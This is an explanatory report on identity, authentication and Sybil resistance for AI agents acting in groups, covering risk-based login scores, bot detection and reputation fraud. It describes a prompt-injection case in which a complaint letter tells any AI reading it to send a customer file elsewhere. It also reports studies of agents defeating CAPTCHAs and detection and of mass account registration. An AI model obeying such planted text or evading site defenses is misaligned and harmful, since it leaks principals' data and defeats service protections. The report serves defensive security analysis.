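# Identity and Authentication When AI Agents Act in Groups

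## What do identification and authentication establish, and what changes when agents act in groups?

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that controls which people and programs may use which accounts, data and services. It works in three steps. Identification establishes which person, organization or program a party is. Authentication checks that the party is the one it claims to be, and authorization determines what it may do. Engineers built most of these systems for people who log in one at a time and for ordinary programs with a fixed job. AI agents fit neither description well. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as calling tools or using accounts, toward a goal.

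The main American guidance on identification and authentication comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers people. In the *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines, NIST notes that a "subject" could be an organization, a device or a service, but restricts the term to natural persons. NIST adds that the guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or access to application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which programs call one another) on somebody's behalf. Agents do both constantly. NIST has since turned to this gap. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what strong authentication for an agent would consist of, and whether an agent's identity should last or expire with its task.

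### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in an insurer's complaints department asks an assistant agent to summarize a customer's file, which is stored in a database with restricted access. The employee is the agent's principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts.

Much of the identification took place long before this request. When the insurer hired the employee, someone checked a passport or similar document, opened an account, and registered a password or security key to it. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* calls this identity proofing and enrollment. Every later check depends on it, because a login can only link a request to an account, which enrollment has linked to a person. The agent may not have gone through any comparable process. It may have its own account, with a record of who is responsible for it, or it may use the employee's.

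The request itself carries an identifier, such as an account number. NIST defines an identifier as belonging to only one entity within a given context. That entity may have several identifiers, however, and NIST's guidelines accept that a person can have multiple digital identities and that a service may not know who is behind them. Providing an identifier only claims an identity, since anyone who knows an account number can type it.

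Authentication backs the claim with evidence. In NIST's model, successful authentication shows that the party possesses and controls an authenticator for the account, such as a password or a device holding a secret key. If the employee has given the agent a password, the database accepts it and opens a session in the employee's name, even though no human is present. The check also does not show why the party wants the file. Many services therefore add a risk score, which measures how unusual a request looks for that account.

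Authorization comes last. The database applies a rule, such as one allowing complaints staff to read complaint files during working hours. Approval means that the rule permits the action. It does not establish whether the employee wanted this file opened, whether the summary needs all of it, or where the contents go next.

### Passwords, tokens, keys and certificates

A credential is whatever a party presents as proof of identity or authority. A password is a familiar example, and anyone who learns it can use it. An API key is roughly the equivalent for software. It is a long string that a service issues to a program, which sends it with each call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that a static API key does not prove identity, because any person or service holding the key can make the call.

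A bearer token has the same weakness but gives narrower access. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define it as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the insurer's case, the employee or the company approves the assistant's access, and the assistant receives a grant, which it exchanges for a token at an authorization server. It then attaches the token to its request to the database. The token can have a scope, such as reading complaint files, and an expiry time, which is 3,600 seconds for the sample token in the standard. The database rejects a request made after the token expires or one outside its scope, such as an attempt to delete a file.

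A stolen token usually does less damage than a stolen password. But under the standard, the client authenticates by presenting the token, so one string serves as both evidence of identity and permission. If the assistant passes the string to a second agent, the database cannot distinguish the assistant from the second agent. Later designs add a record of who is acting for whom.

Public-key signatures let a party prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The party generates two mathematically related keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Applying the private key to a message produces a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key signed exactly that message, and changing one character makes the check fail. To log in, an agent signs a fresh random value chosen by the server, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse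 the signature for a later login. A certificate is a document in which a certificate authority, an organization that others already trust, signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given identifier, such as a name.

All of this assumes that nobody can derive the private key from the public key or forge a signature some other way. Cryptographers sometimes revise such assumptions. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether signature schemes are affected. NIST's newer post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

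A valid signature shows only that the signer had access to the private key. If an agent's private key is stored in an ordinary file, anyone or anything with a copy of that file can produce equally valid signatures.

### How agents differ from human users

"Who is this?" normally has one answer for a human user but several for an agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (with its instructions, tools and credentials), the running instance, which engineers call a workload, and the authority delegated to it. Two insurers may run the same model for quite different jobs, and one insurer may run a single configuration as thousands of simultaneous instances. A credential that establishes one of these four things may therefore not establish the others.

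The most obvious difference is that a person's fingerprint stays with one body, while an operator can copy an agent along with its instructions and, unless special hardware holds the key, its credentials. The original and the copy both match the account record, so neither is an impostor.

Agents may also exist for only a few seconds, so enrolling one the way a company enrolls a long-term employee could take longer than the agent's task. Credentials often remain valid after the agents using them have finished, and NIST's blog post warns that organizations do not always give short-lived agents credentials that expire as quickly as the agents do. A new agent also has no history against which a service could compare its behavior.

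An employee with access to 50,000 files can read only a few dozen in a day, which protects the other files even if the access rule is far too generous. That limit isn't written into the rule, so a hundred copies of an assistant working in parallel remove it without exceeding any permission.

The least familiar difference is that text can steer an agent. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can plant instructions in material the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. The customer's complaint letter might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to send the file to an outside address. An employee would find the sentence odd, but an agent might comply. It would be using a valid credential, from its usual machine, under its principal's authority, so every identity check could be correct and the file would still be sent.

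Sources disagree about how much new machinery these differences require. NIST's blog post treats most of the trouble as decades-old security problems, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions, and existing standards as a foundation for agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles, partly because the same agent can respond differently to the same input, so verifying what it is cannot guarantee what it will do. That argument is weaker than it seems, because a login never guaranteed what an employee would do either. Employees were restrained largely by factors outside the login system, since they work slowly, each is only one person, and they can lose their jobs. The case for new machinery is stronger where those restraints disappear, which happens fastest when agents act in large numbers.

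### Three kinds of group

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous AI agents, linked in a network, that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. Such agents typically adapt to one another and pursue either their own objectives or those of a principal. The term "agent group" is slightly broader and includes agents that merely serve a common purpose, such as a hundred copies that each collect one page of a customer directory and never exchange a message.

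Some groups are teams of agents under one principal. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, which repairs security flaws in software, has agents that analyze code and a separate critique agent that checks each proposed repair before human reviewers see it. One company is responsible for the whole team. It can switch off every agent and, with some effort, give each one its own identity.

Other groups bring together agents of different principals. In a simple case, personal assistants arrange a meeting between two people. The insurer's agent proposes a time, the customer's agent declines it, and each keeps its principal's calendar private. Neither side runs the other's login system or can inspect the other's records. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial NIST project, which focuses on agents inside an organization, which are easier to control.

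In the remaining kind of group, one party secretly runs many accounts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite brigading, in which coordinated accounts flood a site's voting and moderation systems to promote or suppress content. When a single operator runs all of the accounts, the site's records still show separate users. The operator wants the accounts to look like they belong to unrelated principals, so a service cannot distinguish these kinds of group using its account list alone.

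### Three mismatches between identities and actors

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that existing security tools come from settings with relatively stable and well-defined identities. In those settings, a service can reasonably treat an account as representing an actor. This assumption fails for agent groups in three ways.

One actor may have many identities. Rules that count accounts, such as one vote or five password attempts per account, depend on different accounts belonging to different parties, which identifiers don't guarantee. In a Sybil attack, one party exploits this by posing as many independent participants. Sybil attacks are much older than AI agents, but running a thousand convincing accounts used to take either many people or scripts that behaved suspiciously alike. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect adaptive agents to make these campaigns larger and subtler,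 a forecast that follows fairly directly from what agents can already do.

Many actors may also share one identity. If the insurer's assistants all use the employee's account, the access log attributes every read to the employee. After a leak, investigators may be unable to tell which agent opened the file, and cancelling the credential stops all the agents, including those not involved in the leak. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments reuse credentials belonging to people or to existing services. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

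The hardest mismatch arises when actors that are separately and correctly identified, each acting within its rights, do harm in combination. Suppose one of the insurer's agents may read names and policy numbers, another may read policy numbers and diagnoses, and both write to a folder that a third agent turns into a report. The report can match names to diagnoses, which neither source agent could have done alone. Booth and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions, asking how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user may see the result. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue more generally that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They acknowledge that they describe threats that the structure of such systems makes possible, many of which have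 not yet been widely observed. The insurer's example, however, requires no attacker or exotic behavior. Giving each agent its own certificate would make the log easier to read afterwards, but it would not keep names apart from diagnoses, because the rules allowed every individual request.

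## How does risk-based authentication work, and where does it assume a single actor?

Passwords leak, and few people turn on two-factor authentication. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites 2021 figures of 2.5% of Twitter users and about 4% of Facebook users. Risk-based authentication is meant to protect everyone else from attackers who already have the right password. It scores each login for signs of misuse and demands more proof only when the score is high.

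The service first records features of the login, usually including the network address (which also gives the internet provider and country), the browser and operating system, and the time. Some services also record typing or mouse behavior. The service then compares these values with the account's login history and computes a risk score. It lets the visitor in if the score is low, requires a challenge, such as entering a code sent to a phone, if the score is middling, and blocks the login if the score is high. The service adds each successful login to the history, so a new laptop no longer counts as new after a few uses.

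Few companies publish their rules, so researchers test them from outside. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, studied eight popular services this way. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, retested Google, Amazon and Facebook and found that several test cases rarely triggered a check. The basic design has not changed much since. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), a framework for business software, still looks for departures from a baseline.

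### The score

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first open evaluation of such a system. Their score compares two explanations of a login, that a stranger is using the password or that the account's owner is. In its plain form it is:

score = p(x₁)/pᵤ(x₁) × p(x₂)/pᵤ(x₂) × … × aᵤ/lᵤ

Here p(x₁) is how often the first feature, such as the network, has this value across all logins at the service, and pᵤ(x₁) is how often it does across this user's logins. The last term is the account's share of all attacks, aᵤ, divided by its share of all legitimate logins, lᵤ. A service without attack data can assume that every account is equally likely to be attacked.

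The overall frequency is the numerator because, in this plain form, the attacker is assumed to resemble a random visitor to the service. Freeman and colleagues also multiply in a reputation term for each feature, which raises the score for an address with a record of abuse. Multiplying the features together assumes that they vary independently, which the researchers concede isn't quite true, since mobile browsers tend to appear on phone companies' networks. A network the user has never used would have a frequency of zero and make the score infinite, so the researchers reserve a little probability for values not yet in the user's history.

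In an invented example, an account's owner logs in from one country 98% of the time, and 30% of all the service's logins come from there. A login arrives from that country through a cloud provider's network, which accounts for 2% of logins overall and 0.1% of this user's. With the last term set to 1, the score is 0.30/0.98 × 0.02/0.001, or about 6.1. A random stranger's login is therefore about six times as likely as the owner's to have these features. Attacks are rare to begin with, so this doesn't make an attack six times as likely as a genuine login. If the service challenges every score above 1, the visitor has to enter a code. If the login had come through the owner's home provider, which accounts for 10% of logins overall and 95% of this user's, the score would have been about 0.03.

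### How well it works for people

Freeman and colleagues built histories from six months of LinkedIn logins and tested the score on the following six months, using only network address and browser description. They set the threshold so that 10% of legitimate logins would face an extra step. At that threshold, their best version, which also learned how much to weight each feature, caught 95% of the logins in a real botnet attack and 77% of the other known account takeovers. A simple rule that flags any new country would have caught 99% of the botnet logins but under 7% of those takeovers. The comparison is somewhat biased against the simple rule, because LinkedIn already checked countries and these takeovers had slipped past.

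They also simulated attackers. The easiest to catch was a script running at a hosting provider, which the score flagged 99% of the time with 1% false alarms. The score flagged an attacker who copied the victim's browser and country 74% of the time, with 10% false alarms. Without the reputation term, the detection rate for this attacker fell to 19%.

Wiefling and colleagues ran the largest public test, on a login service of the Norwegian telecom company Telenor. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year. They replayed the legitimate logins in order, using Freeman and colleagues' score. Each time, they set the threshold to stop a chosen share of simulated attacks. The table gives the median number of logins per extra check for users with 12 earlier logins.

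| Attacks stopped | Attacker anywhere in the world | Attacker using an address in the victim's country | Attacker also imitating the victim's likely network and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |

This trade-off works well for regular users, but the average user had logged in only 3.8 times and would face more checks. At the 99% setting for the two more capable attackers, people who logged in weekly or less often faced a check at nearly every login, while daily users faced one every fourth login. Between infrequent logins, people update their browsers and get new IP addresses. Wiefling and colleagues also replayed 87 confirmed account takeovers. Stopping 78% of them required a check every six logins, and stopping 90% required one at every login.

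*What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), an earlier study of a much smaller service, followed 780 users for more than 1.8 years and found that small configuration changes could greatly alter both security and convenience. The Telenor results showed broadly the same pattern at a larger scale, but those data end in February 2021, before people began handing their accounts to AI agents.

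### What happens when the owner's agents log in

Suppose the owner of the example account sets up a few agents in that cloud and gives them the password. Their first logins trigger challenges, which the owner clears because the agents are legitimate, and each successful login is added to the account's history. Once the agents account for half of the logins in that history, the cloud's frequency for this user is about 0.5. A login from that cloud then scores 0.30/0.98 × 0.02/0.5, or about 0.012.

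An attacker who has the password and rents a server from the same provider also gets a score of 0.012, which is 500 times lower than before and far below the threshold. It is also lower than the owner's score from home, which has risen to about 0.06 because home logins now make up a smaller part of the history.

A small share of agent logins is enough to cause most of this drop. If agents make one login in twenty, the risk score for a login from a cloud address is already down to about 0.12. Giving cloud addresses a worse reputation wouldn't separate the owner's agents from an attacker either, since it would raise both scores equally. More features help only where the attacker's differ from the agents', and an attacker can often run the same agent product.

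Freeman and colleagues considered attackers who deliberately corrupt the login history, but left the problem to later work, partly because an attacker would have trouble accessing that history. With agents, the account owner corrupts it by accident. The easiest attack to catch in their study was a script running at a hosting provider, which is also roughly how a legitimate cloud agent logs in.

### Identity proofing in levels

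Identity proofing, the check on who someone is before an account opens, also varies with risk. NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which replaced the 2017 version, bases the strength of the check on how much harm an error could do.

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organization describes its service and divides the users into groups by what they can do. For each group, it rates from low to high the harm that would follow if an intruder got in as a member. It then chooses one of three identity assurance levels, based mainly on that rating. The organization adjusts the choice for privacy, ease of use and current threats, and keeps checking how well the controls perform.

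Proofing at level 1 should limit mass attacks and guard against invented identities and the use of stolen personal details. It suits accounts whose users can do little beyond viewing and editing their own information. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* makes comparing the applicant's face with a photo optional at this level. Level 2 adds protection against targeted attacks and basic forgery, for users who could commit financial fraud directly, such as by redirecting a deposit. Level 3 is for people with access to many highly sensitive records, and has to withstand advanced forgery and deception. At the insurer in the earlier example, a customer might need level 1 to correct an address and level 2 to change the bank account that receives a payout. An employee who can open thousands of medical claims might need level 3.

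### Where the single actor comes in

Neither scheme has an explicit rule that it works only for single actors. The restriction follows from what each one measures.

A login history describes somebody's habits only if one party produces the logins. When a person and three agents use an account, pᵤ(x) is an average over all four, and a login passes if it resembles any of them closely enough, so an attacker can imitate whichever is easiest. The challenge also assumes that the party logging in can answer it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that multifactor checks designed for people fail for agents, which log in without an interactive step. A company can exempt its agents from the challenge or have a person answer for them. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company networks, takes the second approach in one scenario. When an administrator's account carries out risky operations so quickly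 that an agent is probably involved, the system stops until the administrator touches a security key. The touch is good evidence that the keyholder is present, but weaker evidence that they understand what the agent is about to do.

The score also depends on stable habits, which is why Telenor's infrequent users faced so many checks. Agents can be far less regular. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded visits by the cloud version of the agent Browser Use from 35 network operators, on machines that reported 2 to 64 processor cores. An account with such an agent will either trigger constant challenges or build a history so broad that almost nothing looks unusual.

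Each score concerns one account, as if activity on the others were unrelated. Other accounts affect it only through the overall frequencies, which change slowly. If a thousand accounts each receive a login that scores 0.5 in the same minute, the formula yields a thousand approvals. Services often limit attempts from one address, but Freeman and colleagues assumed that a botnet operator would vary addresses to avoid such limits. One party with many accounts can similarly keep each account under its own threshold.

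Both schemes are also most effective when identities are hard to establish. Proofing takes documents and time, and a convincing history takes months of ordinary use, but software can maintain a thousand histories as easily as one. Freeman and colleagues foresaw a version of this, in which an attacker creates accounts and logs in to them properly to improve the reputation of certain addresses before using those addresses in an attack. NIST clearly has mass registration in mind too, since one aim of level 1 is to limit "highly scalable attacks". But level 1 is the least demanding check, and it protects the accounts most worth collecting in bulk.

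Finally, the harm rating assumes that one account's permissions limit the damage. NIST asks what an intruder could do as a member of a particular user group. It says that organizations should also consider scale, such as the number of people whom transactions affect, but that number doesn't measure how many accounts one intruder might hold. If a shop gives each new customer a $20 credit, one false account does little harm, but 10,000 cost the shop $200,000. The rating also leaves out harm that several legitimate accounts can do together, as when the insurer's agents match names to diagnoses.

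### Can a site tell an agent from a person?

An obvious fix is to recognize agents when they log in and keep their history separate from their owner's. Several recent studies have measured how feasible this is.

In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested six web agents on websites they had built behind common defenses. These included CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to separate people from programs), computational tasks that make mass visits require a lot of computing power, and free tools from the web security company Cloudflare. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both run on the user's own computer, so their visits come from its usual network address. Claude for Chrome can also use the cookies already in the browser. A risk score based on network and device would therefore rate these visits as the user's own.

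An agent that gets past a defense can still be detected. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on the technical traces of 1,370 visits. Using network addresses alone, it correctly identified the tool or a human visitor 60% of the time. Browser and device details raised this to 93%, and all the traces together, including the opening message of the encrypted connection, gave 99.3%. Modes advertised as stealthy often made agents easier to spot because their disguises were inconsistent. The result is less general than it sounds because the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux machines and the classifier had seen every tool in training.

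Behavior can also distinguish agents from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Several agents pasted text or filled fields directly, and those that typed left only milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for pasting. A classifier using these behaviors had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot.

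On a task missing from its training data, the behavioral classifier's F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of that drop may come from confusing agents with one another, which matters less here. Adding browser details brought the score back above 0.93, but the students used their own computers, which made them easier to tell apart from the agents. Timing is a bigger obstacle for login checks, because the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to perform best and a login takes a few seconds. A site could still use the classifier to intervene later in the session.

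The behavioral clues may not last either. Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome switched from filling a field directly to pressing keys when instructed to, although it still typed inhumanly fast. By November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reported that an agent built to evade detection had passed real sites' defenses on 71 of 80 tasks.

CAPTCHAs have weakened quickly. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of modern puzzles and every agent solved far fewer. *COGNITION* (2025) found that some types, such as counting dice, remained practically unsolvable for the models it tested. It also estimated that as a model's success rate on a type of puzzle rises past 40%, its chance of succeeding within three attempts soon exceeds 80%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), solved 90% of puzzles across ten types.

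Song and colleagues then checked how the models reached their answers, for instance whether a slider had moved along a plausible path. On the eight types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. Models evidently find it harder to pass a check of the process than a check of the answer. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

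Even perfect detection would not solve the worked example, because these classifiers recognize agent products, and the account's owner and a thief with the password can both use the same one. If each sends Claude for Chrome to the insurer's login page, a detector would correctly label both visits "Claude for Chrome" without distinguishing the owner from the thief. Sites may also want to admit some agents, and Fayolle and colleagues give the example of booking a train ticket.

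## What happens when one party controls many identities?

A service relies on counting accounts when it allows one free trial per account, caps each account's requests or ranks sellers by how many buyers praised them. These methods fail against a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem and showed why it is hard to avoid.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store and process data for one another. These systems guard against a bad participant by giving the same task to several participants, but this gives no protection if one party is behind all of them. Douceur therefore distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from the identities it presents.

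In Douceur's model, an identity can be derived from a public key, and an attacker can generate as many key pairs as it likes. Each will authenticate correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature.

### Douceur's argument

A service can learn about a stranger from a trusted issuer, from its own tests, or from participants it has already accepted. Douceur examines the case where there is no trusted issuer and asks how well the other two sources can show that identities belong to different parties.

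Two strangers can directly show that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a service might send each identity a random number and ask for two more numbers such that a hash of all three ends in a set number of binary zeros. Nobody can predict a hash function's output, so the numbers can be found only by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking one takes a single calculation.

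An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the service wants to admit can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone solves the puzzle in 10 seconds, a server 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that time and claim 1,000 identities. Harder puzzles slow the phone and the server by the same factor, so the server can still claim 1,000 identities.

Even this bound holds only if the service tests every identity at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine, and the old phone could collect 8,640 identities in a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a service can make each identity store a large, unique file and keep asking for random pieces of it. However, such a test fills most of every participant's disk for as long as it lasts.

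Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a service accepts anyone whom three accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who passes the initial test three times can use those three identities to admit any number of others. An attacker who can pass only one test at a time can still exploit participants who test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest participants, it can divide them into 100 groups of three and present a different name to each group in turn, gaining 100 identities with three honest vouchers each. A system built to survive a third of its identities being false can then withstand attackers only up to one in 300 of its real participants.

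Three assumptions together would block the attack without an issuer:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- All participants test all identities simultaneously, in coordination across the whole system.
- An identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers in the system.

Douceur considered these assumptions unrealistic for any large system, which leaves the option of a trusted identity issuer. Some systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a system that identifies participants by network address depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change to addressing made for unrelated reasons can remove the protection against one party holding many identities.

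### Why limits on each account fail

Suppose a service allows each account 100 requests an hour. One account would need 500 hours, about three weeks, to send 50,000 requests. A party with 1,000 accounts could send them all in an hour, at 50 requests per account, with no account exceeding its limit. To hold those accounts to a combined 100 requests an hour, the service would have to allow each account only one request every ten hours, which would make the service useless to honest customers.

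Catching accounts one at a time can also leave most of an operator's accounts active. If an operator has 500 accounts and each has an independent 1% chance of detection, the service has about a 99.3% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), but on average it catches only five. If the service can link any caught account to all the others, for instance through a shared payment card, the operator has about a 99.3% chance of losing all 500.

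In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of spreading more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot's was in the thousands because it sent 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed these exchanges with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

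Anthropic used network addresses, details recorded with each request and other technical traces to attribute each campaign to a developer. In some cases, other companies provided supporting evidence. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. A typical prompt looked harmless alone, but tens of thousands of variations targeted the same narrow ability. This information comes from Anthropic, the accuser, and can't show how many accounts it failed to detect.

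### What a false account costs

Most platforms try to make registration harder by texting a code to the applicant's phone, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study in *Science*. This makes phone companies identity issuers, though they don't advertise that role. Vendors with racks of SIM cards rent out phone numbers for long enough to receive the code.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo ID rules. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. At those prices, the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost $4,930 in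 Japan and $260 in the United States.

These figures understate the full cost, because a verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block, whereas a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. An operator also pays for network addresses and for running the accounts. But even at ten times the average American price, replacing the five accounts lost in the detection example would cost $13.

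The text-message check also has the timing weakness that Douceur identified. One SIM can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, because each platform usually needs the number only briefly. Asking for another code at unpredictable times would force the vendor to keep the number available, much as the storage test ties up a disk, but it would also lock out honest users who had changed their number.

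### What agents add to older botnets

Douceur's paper opens with the researcher Judith Donath's remark that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to be a serious limit. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models loosen that limit. A model can write in a different voice for each account, reply sensibly to strangers and keep track of what each account has said.

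Services commonly detect coordinated accounts by looking for behavior too similar to be independent, such as dozens of accounts posting the same sentence within a minute. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of agents to vary their wording and timing enough to escape such checks, while still working toward one goal and adapting to how people respond. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) points out that conventional detectors also rely on each bot's behavior staying roughly the same over time, whereas a bot driven by a language model can change its behavior.

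In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), researchers gave simulated agent-run accounts a realistic web of connections as well as plausible posts. Detectors that analyze such connections had F1 scores between 85% and 95% on older bot datasets, but between 60% and 70% on the new accounts. Even when a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, ran the accounts, detection accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% for accounts from two earlier simulators. Because the test compares different datasets, it doesn't isolate how much of the drop came from the connections. The results suggest that an operator can run hard-to-detect accounts without an expensive model or much human labor.

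Such accounts do not necessarily change anyone's mind. Olejnik and colleagues ran simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded shifts in the simulated audience's beliefs, but they say the results do not estimate real persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Persuasion matters less for access control, because an account can claim a free credit or use up a quota without persuading anyone.

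### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, shows that the number of accounts means little when new identities are free. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an account was run by an AI or by a person with a script.

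However, the 88-to-1 average is misleading. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users. If Wiz's total includes them, the remaining half million average about 29 per owner. One person with one agent could create most of a site's membership, which is stronger evidence of the underlying problem than the overall average.

Most registered agents also did very little. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found posts and comments from only 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Four accounts, acting within fractions of a second of one another, wrote 32% of all comments, but their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. An ordinary limit on each account would have stopped the worst flooding. An operator who spread the same comments over thousands of agents would have been harder to notice.

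Researchers disagree about how often one party controlled many agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts, matching activity times, numbered names and agents replying to themselves. It found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7%. In the largest operation, the same command to create a cryptocurrency token was posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. The 13.7% figure could be too high, because an agent that replies to itself may not share an owner with any other agent. It could also be too low, because better-disguised groups would show none of these signs.

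*Form Without Function* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that there were no bot farms. It examined 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that were linked to Moltbook agents and found that 99.99% controlled exactly one agent. But it also classed 71.1% of those X accounts as ghost accounts, and the median account had no followers. Someone with fifty X accounts would appear in these data as fifty independent owners, and the Cambridge index puts the average price of verifying an X account at $0.10. The one-to-one match is therefore weak evidence of how many people were involved.

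### Reputation fraud

Agents need some way to judge the strangers they do business with, such as a shared record of past dealings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains how false identities corrupt such a record. A malicious agent registers identities A, B, C and D, then uses A, B and C to report good experiences with D. Another agent checks D's history, sees three apparently independent endorsements, and trusts D.

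Suppose the registry averages ratings from 0 to 100, and D has already cheated two real customers, who each rated it 0. Perfect ratings from A, B and C raise its average to 60. If buyers require an average of 90, D needs 18 perfect false ratings in total, nine for every honest complaint. The complaints remain in the record, but buyers who look only at the average won't see them. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarize what others say about an agent, which would make the complaints count for even less.

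The remedy in the example is to tie each identity to a verified principal. The registry can then detect that one party controls A, B, C and D and ignore the endorsements, which returns D's average to 0. This wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over other people's agents, a case the report also describes, because those agents would be tied to different principals.

Fraud of this kind already appears to be widespread in one live system. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can rate it. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but the rule only compares wallet addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening another wallet. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the records from three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, covering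 more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents whose scores they affected | Rated agents with no valid ratings after removal | Median cost of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

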